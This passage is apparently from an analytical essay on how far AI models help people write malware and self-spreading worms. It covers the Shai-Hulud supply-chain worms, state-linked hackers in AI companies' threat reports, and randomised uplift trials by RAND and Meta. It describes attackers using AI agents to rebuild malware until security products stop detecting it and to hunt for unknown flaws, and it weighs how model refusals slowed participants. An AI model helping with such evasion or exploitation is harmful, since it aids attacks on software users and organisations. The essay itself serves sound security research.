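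Unit 42's wording also becomes more confident as its report goes on. In the summary, it makes its assessment with moderate confidence, but in the conclusion it says it has "observed" AI-generated content in the campaign. It then compares this with an earlier attack on a programming tool called Nx, in which the attackers used AI tools for reconnaissance. Using AI for reconnaissance isn't evidence that a model wrote either piece of malware.

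### TeamPCP's claim that the worm was "vibe coded"

TeamPCP published the source code of Mini Shai-Hulud with a note calling the code a gift. According to SC World's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge*, the note also read, "Is it vibe coded? Yes." Taken literally, this means the group had a model do most of the programming.

The note at least refers to the real worm. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) matched the published code to files from earlier attacks and found in it 19 of the 22 techniques that analysts had attributed to TeamPCP. Datadog called the code "production-grade" and described a tidy, modular design. That doesn't contradict the group's claim, since a model wrote nearly all of VoidLink, which was also well organised.

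TeamPCP knew how it had written the worm, but it had reasons to exaggerate the model's role. Saying that a chatbot wrote the code is a good way to humiliate the large companies it infected. The group was also about to offer other criminals a prize for using the worm, and people are more likely to enter a contest if the tools look easy to make and change. The release wasn't entirely honest in other respects either. Security Boulevard's *TeamPCP Takes Cover by Releasing Source Code on GitHub, Spurs Copycats* (2026) reports that its files carried false dates, and that OX Security, among the first to find them, thought TeamPCP might be trying to confuse investigators about who was behind later attacks.

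A member who called himself T gave a different account in an interview with Erez Yalon. In Yalon's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, T says, in a machine translation from Hebrew, that the group writes its malware "manually but also with the help of AI". He insisted that people did all the work of learning how the targeted tools functioned. He added that a child with scripts from a language model could not repeat the attacks, even with the source code and the published analyses.

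T was boasting too, but about the group's skill, so he had as much reason to play down the model's contribution as the writer of the note had to play it up. Both said that a model wrote some of the code, and their opposing motives make that claim more credible. Neither said how much it wrote, or whether that was the difficult part.

T may also have been describing an earlier period. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) links the name T to the group's self-described spokesperson, who said he had stopped committing crimes for TeamPCP in March 2026. If that is true and he is the person Yalon interviewed, he left before the group released Mini Shai-Hulud. He might still have known how his former colleagues worked, but his account would be weaker evidence of how they wrote that worm.

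### What the authors could already do

It is unclear who wrote the 2025 worms. KrebsOnSecurity attributes Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, but Intel 471, a company that tracks cybercrime, says the group emerged in November 2025 and gives it a timeline separate from the first worm's. The emojis from 2025 and the "vibe coded" note from 2026 may therefore come from different people.

Much more is known about TeamPCP's experience. The security company Oligo found that the group shared internet domains, scripts and other infrastructure with attackers who had been active since 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that those attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers and often used techniques that let an attack spread by itself. Oligo also thinks TeamPCP ran a 2025 campaign in which malware spread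 between hijacked computers used for AI work.

Oligo could not tell whether TeamPCP is the older group under a new name, shares some of its members or only worked closely with it. If it is the same group or shares members, people in TeamPCP were launching self-spreading attacks before ChatGPT was available. If the groups only worked together, TeamPCP still had access to experienced people and their code.

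The spokesperson's account also suggests some experience. He told KrebsOnSecurity that he had grown up writing malware and entering capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into prepared systems, and that he had already carried out large-scale attacks. But he also said he was "nowhere close to a skill level where I am comfortable" and might need another five years. Brian Krebs, who interviewed him, said in the Risky Business podcast *Brian Krebs on TeamPCP Arrests* (2026) that he tended to believe the spokesperson had stepped back. The spokesperson's background may therefore be a poor guide to that of the people who wrote the 2026 worms.

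On 26 August 2026 Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being principal participants in TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). KrebsOnSecurity says the younger man is the spokesperson it interviewed. Their ages are weak evidence of their ability, and other people probably contributed to the worms. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, describes TeamPCP as a community of "individually-skilled actors" without a single operator.

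Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, who has followed the group closely, thinks AI did make a difference. He told KrebsOnSecurity that attackers used to face a large gap between reading about a technique and using it reliably against many targets. They had to understand the research, adapt the code, fix what went wrong and build the infrastructure around it. Language models have "compressed that gap significantly", he said, so people can now attack on a large scale without the discipline that used to come with that ability.

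TeamPCP's record fits this description in some ways. One technique in the TanStack attack had appeared in an earlier attack, in March 2025, and security companies had published analyses of it. A model could have helped the group turn those analyses into working code. But programmers copied published techniques before language models existed, and T said that people, not models, had done the learning. Eriksen is an outside observer, and his comments are about attackers in general. He gives no example of something TeamPCP did with a model that it couldn't have done before.

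None of these reports isolates the model's contribution. Unlike VoidLink's investigators, analysts of the Shai-Hulud worms have mostly had finished code, with no record of how it was written. Krebs reports that a member of ShinyHunters, another criminal group, copied TeamPCP's internal conversations and shared them with police and researchers. If TeamPCP's members discussed how they used models, those conversations might show which parts of the code the models wrote.

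The most likely explanation for now is that a model helped TeamPCP write this worm faster. The group probably included people who could write a worm without AI. The model might also have let a less skilled member contribute code he couldn't have written alone, but there is no direct evidence of that.

### Copycats and the released source code

TeamPCP's release let criminals get a worm without writing one. The code came with full deployment instructions, according to OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*. GitHub removed the files, but other users had already copied them. TeamPCP then launched a contest, offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used the worm in the biggest attack, measured by how often people downloaded the packages the entrant had compromised. The security company Dataminr, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, believed that TeamPCP mainly wanted to find recruits and buy the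 access they stole.

OX Security reported almost immediately that independent criminals were modifying the code. Its main example was an account that had proposed a change to make the worm run on another operating system. But OX also suspected that the account belonged to someone in TeamPCP, partly because both were fond of cats, though it said it couldn't be sure. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud Copycats and the TanStack Wave* describes four malicious npm packages that a single person uploaded within 24 hours, which look more like an outsider's work.

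Some attackers changed little in later waves. Unit 42 found that Miasma came from the published code and used substantially the same methods. In September 2026, Aikido found a version that researchers had already documented, which had reappeared after 111 days. Whoever reused it may have added nothing to the worm.

An attacker doesn't need a language model to reuse a finished worm. A beginner like the hypothetical Marek might manage it by following the instructions, but he would still need a way in that the source code doesn't supply, such as a stolen account that can publish packages. Miasma's attacker gained access to a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, and ChainDrop began with the account of a popular package's maintainer.

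The release of Shai-Hulud's source code could also explain any growth in the number of people releasing worms. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm’s Source Code* concludes that the release made sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, and many security companies say the same about AI. Because AI models were improving in the same months, just comparing the number of worm operators in 2025 and 2026 could not separate the effect of AI from that of the shared code.

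Timing is a better test, because TeamPCP released the code on a single evening, while models improved over many months. A sudden rise in new operators after 12 May would suggest that the code was responsible, while a slow rise that began earlier would fit the spread of better models. The copycat that Phoenix Security described appeared soon after the release, which suggests that the code made the difference in that case.

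The larger waves are too few to settle the question. The table lists five in the eight months before the release and five in the five months after it. The rate was higher after the release, but the list isn't complete and TeamPCP may have launched some of the later waves itself. SecurityWeek reported that Ben Ronallo of the software security company Black Duck had predicted a "sustained and significant spike" in attacks, but these ten waves don't clearly show one. With so few waves, it's also unlikely that a large group of newcomers was releasing major worms of this kind, whether with a model's help or with TeamPCP's code.

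The release also changed what counts as uplift. Before 12 May, someone who wanted a worm like this had to write it, buy it or find a partner who could make it. Since then a free one has been available, so a model adds less for anyone willing to use that worm unchanged. A model could still help a user who gets stuck on the instructions or wants a different version. If T is right that a child couldn't repeat the attacks even with the source code, a model could help a lot, but he had an obvious interest in making the attacks sound difficult.

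### What these worms imply about the exploit bottleneck

None of the reports on these worms describes an elite exploit, which Halstead and Righetti consider the hardest part of building a destructive worm. Unit 42 says that every wave before 11 May began with a stolen or phished credential. The TanStack attack instead exploited three weaknesses in one project's automated publishing setup. The worms then spread because registries accept new versions from anyone with the right credentials and developers trust what they install.

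People can therefore write worms that reach hundreds of packages without overcoming the obstacle that Halstead and Righetti emphasise. Their argument is about destructive worms, though, and the Shai-Hulud worms mostly steal credentials, so these worms don't refute it. The Shai-Hulud worms also mainly reach developers' computers and the servers that build software, whereas WannaCry could infect ordinary office and hospital computers directly.

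Still, the November version and Mini Shai-Hulud could both steal data and, in some circumstances, delete a victim's files. In March 2026 TeamPCP had added a program for wiping computers in Iran to one of its other attacks, although nobody knows whether it ever ran there. T told Yalon that this was "more for fun". TeamPCP's behaviour is a reason to think that Halstead and Righetti's 4 per cent figure for the willingness of experienced teams to release a destructive worm is too low, though the group never tried to destroy data everywhere it could.

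A worm that mainly steals can still cause large costs. Police think cleaning up after TeamPCP could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to iTnews. That is less than Halstead and Righetti's lowest estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya.

Defenders also have an advantage against these worms that they lacked against WannaCry, because the few companies that run the main registries and publishing tools can change the rules for everybody at once. In late July 2026 GitHub added a three-day delay to a tool that automatically fetches new versions of packages, giving researchers time to find infected ones. ChainDrop still got into more than 430 packages about a week later. A delay can protect people who wait to update, but it doesn't stop an attacker from publishing with stolen credentials.

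Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep said ChainDrop's methods were nothing new after Shai-Hulud. By October the commentator Rod Trent was calling such attacks ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026). Familiar methods are easier to copy, with or without AI. Much of the work is also ordinary programming with well-documented services, which models do well. If models start enabling beginners to write worms, the first may be worms like these, because the beginners wouldn't have to find an advanced exploit.

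## State-linked hackers in the reports of AI companies

Hackers who work for governments were writing advanced malware long before language models existed. Russia released NotPetya more than five years before ChatGPT came out. These hackers are therefore unlikely to need a model to write malware, but a model might let them build things they couldn't build before, or let a government get the same work from fewer of them. Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which companies describe malicious activity they have observed. The earliest reports describe hackers getting help with simple scripts. By 2026, some hackers were using AI agents to rebuild their malware and search for unknown software flaws.

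### The first disclosures in 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, working together, described five state-linked groups that had used OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups mostly looked up public information, translated text, found errors in code and did basic coding tasks. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) gives more detail about the coding.

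| Group | Linked to | Coding help it sought |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Basic scripts for handling files and selecting data |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Basic scripts and help with web technologies |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Code for apps and websites, fixes for errors, and code to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Scripts and help with developing tools |
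| Salmon Typhoon | China | Fixes for coding errors, and apparently malicious code, which the model refused to write |

Most of this is work that an office programmer might give a chatbot. OpenAI said these uses were consistent with earlier tests, in which outside security experts found that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious tasks beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. Microsoft had seen no particularly novel techniques and no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring closely.

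OpenAI's comparison with other tools was sensible, because hackers without a model would still have had those tools. But its conclusion applies to the models of 2023, and the five groups had little need for basic scripts. The same help could benefit a beginner like the hypothetical Marek much more than Russian military intelligence.

A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described two operations that appeared to come from China. One seemed to involve surveillance, and the other produced anti-American articles in Spanish. The people behind them may have had state backing, but these cases are not evidence about how much models help people write malware.

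### Google's reports of 2025 and 2026

Google's reports cover its own model, Gemini, and attacks that its security staff investigate elsewhere. They describe three kinds of activity that are easy to confuse, so the table lists them separately. It uses Google's names for groups and programs.

| Google's report | Help with writing attack code | Phishing and research | Malware that calls a model |
|---|---|---|---|
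| November 2025 | Iranian, Chinese and North Korean groups | Phishing messages, translation and research on cryptocurrency | PROMPTSTEAL, used by Russia's APT28; PROMPTFLUX, an experiment by an unknown author |
| February 2026 | China's APT41 and UNC795; Iran's APT42 | Profiles of people at defence companies | HONESTCUE, an experiment by one person or a small group |
| May 2026 | China's APT27, North Korea's APT45 and Russia-linked hackers | Staff hierarchies of large companies | PROMPTSPY, which spies on Android phones |

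The November 2025 report says that attackers no longer use AI just for productivity and have begun using "novel AI-enabled malware". These programs are novel because they call a model while they run, not because they show a leap in what people can write. One example is APT28's LameHug, which Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. APT28 overlaps with Forest Blizzard, which had sought help with basic scripts in the 2024 disclosures, and it was using LameHug by June 2025. The program used a model to write short commands for collecting documents and system information. Hackers as experienced as APT28's could have written those commands themselves, so LameHug isn't evidence that they needed a model to make malware.

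For hackers who used Gemini to write code, Google Threat Intelligence Group mostly repeated its January 2025 finding that they were becoming more productive but not gaining novel capabilities. APT41 asked Gemini for help with code for several tools, including one for controlling infected computers. A North Korean group tried to develop code to steal cryptocurrency.

In two other cases in the November report, Gemini seems more likely to have given hackers an ability they lacked. TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state group, used Gemini for research while it moved from public hacking tools to malware of its own, which Google calls an evolution in the group's capability. The group also showed Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. This was careless, but the group may still program well. A suspected Chinese group used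 Gemini to attack cloud systems that it didn't know well. Google doesn't say whether either group could have learned the same things from manuals or colleagues, or how much longer that would have taken.

By February 2026, Google could connect more of what hackers did with Gemini to real attacks. In the clearest example, a group that Google hasn't linked to any country used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all those accounts. Gemini's connection to malware was less direct. APT42 used it to debug and generate code for new malware, and UNC795 used it several days a week to fix code, although Gemini refused UNC795's requests for prohibited capabilities. Google concluded that no state group had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

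Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a shift to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Its examples are mainly about volume. APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, building a collection of exploits that Google thinks would have been impractical to manage without AI. APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, which probably hid where its attacks came from. Russia-linked hackers attacked Ukrainian organisations with two programs in which a model had written harmless filler code, apparently as a disguise. None of these examples shows a group making a kind of malware that it could not make before.

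The strongest sign of a new ability in the May report involves criminals rather than state-linked hackers. Google found an exploit for a previously unknown flaw and had high confidence that a model had helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit. The script contained tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. The score makes the evidence stronger than comments alone would, because people seldom invent one for a flaw that nobody has reported. This evidence shows that a model wrote at least part of the script, but it is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The exploit was also far from elite, because it only let someone with a valid username and password get past a second login check.

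In September and November 2026, Google shifted its focus to AI systems that carry out attacks with little supervision. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that one Chinese group had several models write exploit scripts and debug errors while it tried to build an automated attack system. The news site Cybersecurity Dive also covered the September report and said defenders should now expect AI to play some part in future attacks.

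*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, thought most attackers weren't using groundbreaking methods. He said they were still going after known flaws that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale".

### GTG-20006 and the upkeep of malware

The best-documented Russian case comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company calls the hackers GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At least one of the hackers spoke Russian. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence companies and think tanks.

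GTG-20006 took email records from at least eight organisations and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi to spy on guests connected with Ukraine.

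GTG-20006 used AI agents to maintain its malware. Spies who write their own malware normally have to change or replace it once antivirus companies learn to recognise it. GTG-20006 had agents check whether security products were detecting its programs and, if so, rebuild them until the products no longer did. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it says only that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't say how long it took to rebuild the malware or how often the new version escaped detection during a real attack.

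Faster rebuilding helps some attackers much more than others. Suppose a group has one set of tools, which works for *D* days before security products detect it, and the group then needs *R* days to rebuild it. The share of time in which the group can use its tools is:

share of time usable = D / (D + R)

| Days until detection | Usable with a 10-day rebuild | Usable with a 1-day rebuild | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
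| 20 | 67% | 95% | 1.4-fold |
| 2 | 17% | 67% | 4-fold |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a group that rebuilds its tools ten times faster doesn't get ten times as many days to attack. The group gains the most days when defenders are quick, because it would otherwise spend most of its time rebuilding. A group that keeps spare tools ready would gain fewer days, though it would still save labour.

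If GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, it had skilled malware authors before it used Claude. Its Android malware was an existing spying program under another name. Anthropic describes agents developing and modifying the tools, but it doesn't say how much of the original malware Claude wrote. The case fits the idea that models speed up skilled hackers much better than the idea that they help unskilled people start writing malware.

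### GTG-10007 and the two undergraduates

Anthropic also describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, who probably lived in Changsha, in southern China. Two were undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries and companies in education, energy and finance. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company. It also reached a retailer's internal systems and showed that it could change them, and it obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

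The search for software flaws is more relevant to writing worms. Claude worked around the clock, even while the hackers were away, examining security products and network equipment, proposing possible flaws, and writing and testing exploits for them. The hackers confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product in their own laboratory, and the same research produced working exploits for several families of network equipment. One part of the project produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, but some may not be real, because models can report flaws that don't exist. The hackers built the system, used its results and took part in break-ins.

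Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these were elite exploits. An exploit for a firewall could give an attacker complete control and still not qualify if too few systems used that firewall. But the group was at least working on the kind of task that Halstead and Righetti consider the main obstacle to a destructive worm, and it did so without Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. All the hacking cases in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

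The undergraduates are poor examples of new malware authors. Unlike Hayashi, who couldn't program at all, they were studying computing, and one had worked in the security industry and was applying for a job that involved attacking systems. Someone with that background could plausibly write malware without a model.

Finding unknown flaws in a security product is much harder, and most computing students couldn't do it. Claude may therefore have given the two students, or others in the group, an ability that would otherwise have taken them years to acquire, which would be entry by trained people. However, Anthropic doesn't say which members did this research or whether any of them had found such flaws before. A record of the students' earlier work, such as flaws they had reported to software companies, would help settle the question.

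### Whether they gained abilities or saved labour

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals, and that state and criminal hackers now differ mainly in what they want, not in how sophisticated they are. It bases this partly on the similar methods of GTG-20006 and the hacktivist GTG-50029. But similar methods don't imply equal ability, and GTG-50029's skill before using AI is unknown. GTG-20006 also had an established set of tools and, if the attribution is right, government support.

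The report's evidence about labour is more convincing. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that hackers had delegated much of their research, programming and data processing to models. GTG-10007 did discover unknown flaws, but attackers can exploit a new flaw in a familiar way. Anthropic's account suggests that the groups were mostly doing established kinds of work faster or on a larger scale.

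Nobody has measured how many operators AI replaced in these campaigns. Anthropic estimates that such campaigns would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier, but it doesn't publish the size of GTG-20006 or GTG-10007, or compare either with a similar group that worked without AI. It says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale measure how much more a group did, but not whether it did anything it couldn't have done before.

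Saving labour could also let small organisations take on large projects, as it could for lone experts like VoidLink's developer. If a campaign once needed ten programmers and now needs three, a large intelligence service could use the other seven to run more campaigns. A small contractor with only three programmers could run such a campaign for the first time. The firm would gain a new ability even though none of its programmers had learned a new skill. GTG-10007 might be an example, but Anthropic's evidence isn't detailed enough to tell.

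Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins it investigated, so more automation doesn't always mean more harm. Automation may save a group a lot of labour without increasing the damage per attack.

### Whether any of these groups made a worm

PROMPTFLUX is the only program in these accounts that tries to spread by itself. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it tries to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders. Its main purpose is to have Gemini rewrite its code, but its developer had disabled that function in at least one version. Google considered the program experimental and unable, in its state at the time, to compromise a device or network.

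PROMPTFLUX is also weak evidence about state-linked hackers or about help with writing worms. Google hasn't attributed it to anyone, and its file names resemble those that financially motivated criminals use. The program calls a model, but Google doesn't claim that a model helped someone write the code that spreads it. People were writing programs that copy themselves to removable drives long before language models existed.

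Anthropic's September 2026 report describes no self-spreading malware in its accounts of hacking. GTG-20006 used AI to move between computers inside its victims' networks, but the group's members directed the AI. Google's May 2026 report covers TeamPCP's March attacks on software packages but does not describe a worm.

The absence of worms from these reports is weak evidence that these groups couldn't write one. Spies usually want to stay hidden, and a worm that spreads by itself can attract attention within hours. States sometimes release one anyway, as happened with NotPetya. A state that wanted to do so again could also avoid American AI companies by having its programmers run an open-weight model on its own computers.

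### What each company can see

Each company sees only how a group uses its own models. Google found that one Chinese group used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. The people behind the first of the two Chinese operations from 2025 that OpenAI described had also used, or tried to use, another American laboratory's model. If such a group sent its easy questions to one company and its hard ones to another, the companies would form different impressions of its skill.

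Google can partly make up for this because its staff also investigate break-ins. It found the criminals' exploit even though it didn't believe they had used Gemini. PROMPTSTEAL called an open-weight model from China, so it wouldn't have appeared in the logs of Gemini or ChatGPT.

The companies also choose their cases for different reasons, so comparing their reports is a risky way to measure progress. Microsoft tracked 160 state-linked groups in 2024 and published five that it thought best represented techniques worth watching. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases for 2026, and that they aren't typical. Some of the apparent change between 2024 and 2026 may come from this difference in selection. The change is probably still real, because none of the five groups in 2024 had anything like GTG-20006's automated rebuilding. Measuring how common such use is would take a much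 larger set of cases, such as the 832 banned accounts.

Attribution is uncertain too. Companies infer who is behind an attack from language, working methods, targets and technical connections, and they often describe a group as only "suspected" of working for a country. Anthropic calls GTG-10007 an espionage operation and says the group gathered material that matched the interests of state intelligence, but names no government sponsor. It also says the group aimed all its hands-on attacks at victims in China, which is odd for a Chinese intelligence operation. The hackers might have been contractors, criminals or students trying to build a reputation. If they had no state behind them, their exploits would be stronger evidence that a model can give small groups abilities that used to require a government's resources.

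## The RAND trial of people attacking with and without AI

An AI company's logs can show what a hacker asked a model to do, but not what the hacker would have achieved without it. A randomised trial can estimate this, and the UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned one from RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that the chatbots of 2025 helped people complete a whole attack, although the chatbots did seem to help beginners get started.

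### How the trial worked

Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of capture-the-flag challenges. RAND randomly gave half of them access to AI and did not let the other half use it. RAND also grouped the participants by skill and compared novices with "technical" participants.

The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues add in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, and that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity.

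The challenges formed three attack chains, sequences of steps from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each chain had a series of questions, so the researchers could see how far people got as well as whether they finished.

Random assignment gives the trial an advantage over the cases in threat reports. Hackers who choose to use a model may, for example, be more ambitious or less skilled than those who don't, and an investigator can mistake that difference for the model's effect. Random assignment tends to even out such differences between the groups, though less reliably when the groups are small.

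### Completions and speed

On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI access, and the share of technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Across the three chains, the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced differences that large.

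The results for the harder chains show no difference between the groups, and they are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable ordinary users to carry out these attacks within a day. If none of the roughly 78 people with AI access had finished a chain, the true success rate for people like them would probably be below 4 per cent. A few people may have succeeded, so that limit could be somewhat higher.

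These results are much less informative about smaller benefits. A chatbot might have helped someone get halfway through a hard chain instead of a tenth of the way, and the completion rate would still have been zero.

Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it. Technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

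The speed figures may understate how much AI helped, because they cover only people who finished. Novices who finish without a model are likely to be the most capable and would be fairly quick anyway, whereas a model may help weaker novices finish too, and their slower times reduce the group's average speed. The eight-hour limit has a similar effect because it excludes the slowest people, more of whom are probably in the group without AI.

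Because of the time limit, helping novices work faster can also look like enabling them to do something they otherwise couldn't. Some of the 18-point gain may come from novices who could have finished without AI if they had had more time. Researchers could measure how much by giving participants who run out of time several more days.

### Why an 18-point gap can be insignificant

An 18-point gain sounds large, but in a small trial it can come down to a handful of people. Statisticians measure how much a gap would vary by chance with its standard error. If a share p<sub>1</sub> of n<sub>1</sub> people finish with a model, and a share p<sub>2</sub> of n<sub>2</sub> people finish without one, the standard error of the gap is:

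SE = √( p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/n<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)/n<sub>2</sub> )

The true gap plausibly lies within about two standard errors of the measured gap. If that range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Suppose that 16 of 40 novices finish with a model and 9 of 40 finish without one. These numbers are invented for illustration. The gap is 17.5 points, and its standard error is:

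√( 0.4 × 0.6/40 + 0.225 × 0.775/40 ) ≈ 0.10, or 10 points

The plausible range therefore runs from slightly below zero to 37 percentage points, so the model might have no effect or might more than double the share of novices who succeed. If two more people without a model had finished, the gap would have shrunk to 12.5 points.

The table shows how the range narrows when the completion rates stay the same and the groups grow.

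| People in each group | Finished with a model | Finished without | Standard error | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16 | 9 | 10 points | −2 to 37 points |
| 80 | 32 | 18 | 7 points | 3 to 32 points |
| 160 | 64 | 36 | 5 points | 8 to 27 points |

A trial with 40 people in each group would need a true gap of nearly 30 points to have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. It can easily miss a smaller effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of would-be attackers had the same model.

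The claim that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still, because it compares two uncertain gaps. If 24 of 40 technical participants finished with a model and 22 of 40 finished without one, their gap would be 5 percentage points, and the novices' gap would be 12.5 points larger. The standard error of that difference would be 15 points, so its plausible range would run from −17 to 42 points. Aguirre and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing only that the pattern "may be indicative" of skill-levelling, in which a tool helps weaker people more than stronger ones.

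"No significant uplift" is therefore a fair summary of the whole-chain results, but "no uplift" would be wrong. Most of the estimates that Aguirre and colleagues highlight favour the people with AI, and favour novices more than technical participants, which is some evidence that AI helped. However, completing a challenge and completing it quickly aren't independent measures, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

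### Help with the first steps

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which helps with every step. They think the models gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Help at the start of an attack can leave the completion rate almost unchanged, because the attacker has to succeed at every step. The example below uses an invented four-step attack and assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

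| | Chance of success at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% |
| A model that helps only with the first step | 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 11% |
| A model that helps a little with every step | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 13% |
| A model that helps a lot with every step | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 66% |

Any trial would detect a rise from 50 to 90 per cent in the chance of passing the first step, but that rise adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of finishing. A worm author faces the same problem. In the earlier calculation for individual professionals, an elite exploit alone made much less difference than an exploit combined with help on the rest of the worm.

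Later steps are also harder to study. Fewer people reach them, so the estimates are less certain. And if a model helps less skilled people get through the first step, the group that reaches the second step with a model will be less skilled on average than the group that reaches it without one. Comparing the two groups at the second step would then understate how much the model helps.

It is unclear how much of the onboarding effect came from motivation. A volunteer who gets stuck in a hacking exercise can give up without losing anything, and an encouraging chatbot might be enough to keep them going. Someone who expects to make money from an attack already has a reason to continue, so encouragement might add little. But many people who consider cybercrime probably give up quickly too. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who are more persistent because they have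 AI.

### The cost of refusals

Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer them. Of those, 40 per cent had to follow up three or more times, which is about one in five of everyone with AI access, or roughly 16 people. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial did not measure how many more people would have finished if the models had never refused. RAND would have needed a third group with unrestricted models to measure that. Comparing people who were refused with people who weren't would not be a good substitute, because those who were refused may have asked for more direct help or reached more sensitive parts of the challenge.

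The results therefore apply to models with safeguards, and an unrestricted model might have helped more. The models in Halstead and Righetti's main scenario had no safeguards. The exercise was also too short, at eight hours, to test monitoring and account bans well, since these may take days or weeks to stop someone.

Refusals also annoyed people in a less controlled setting, a 24-hour university hacking contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants, several of whom said refusals were the most frustrating part of using AI. The researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood what had gone wrong, because AI agents working alone on the same challenges did not have the same problems.

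### Meta's trial with Llama 3

Researchers had begun running similar comparisons soon after ChatGPT's release. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) includes a June 2023 experiment in which people with varying hacking experience used either ChatGPT or search engines to complete cyber war games. In 2024 Meta published a trial of its Llama 3 405B model as part of a wider set of security tests.

For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but did not specialise in security. Everyone spent an hour on one hacking challenge without a model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges.

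With Llama 3, the non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant. One expert said the AI was "as bad as I am" at this kind of challenge, and no non-expert completed every phase of a challenge, even with the model.

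Meta's design was weaker than RAND's because everyone worked without the model first. Participants had just practised for an hour when they started using Llama 3, which could have made the model look more helpful than it was. It could also have looked less helpful than it was, because some second sessions ran into participants' scheduled meetings and some participants let the model finish long answers to give the observers a complete record. Wan and colleagues list all three problems and acknowledge that their test could detect only large effects.

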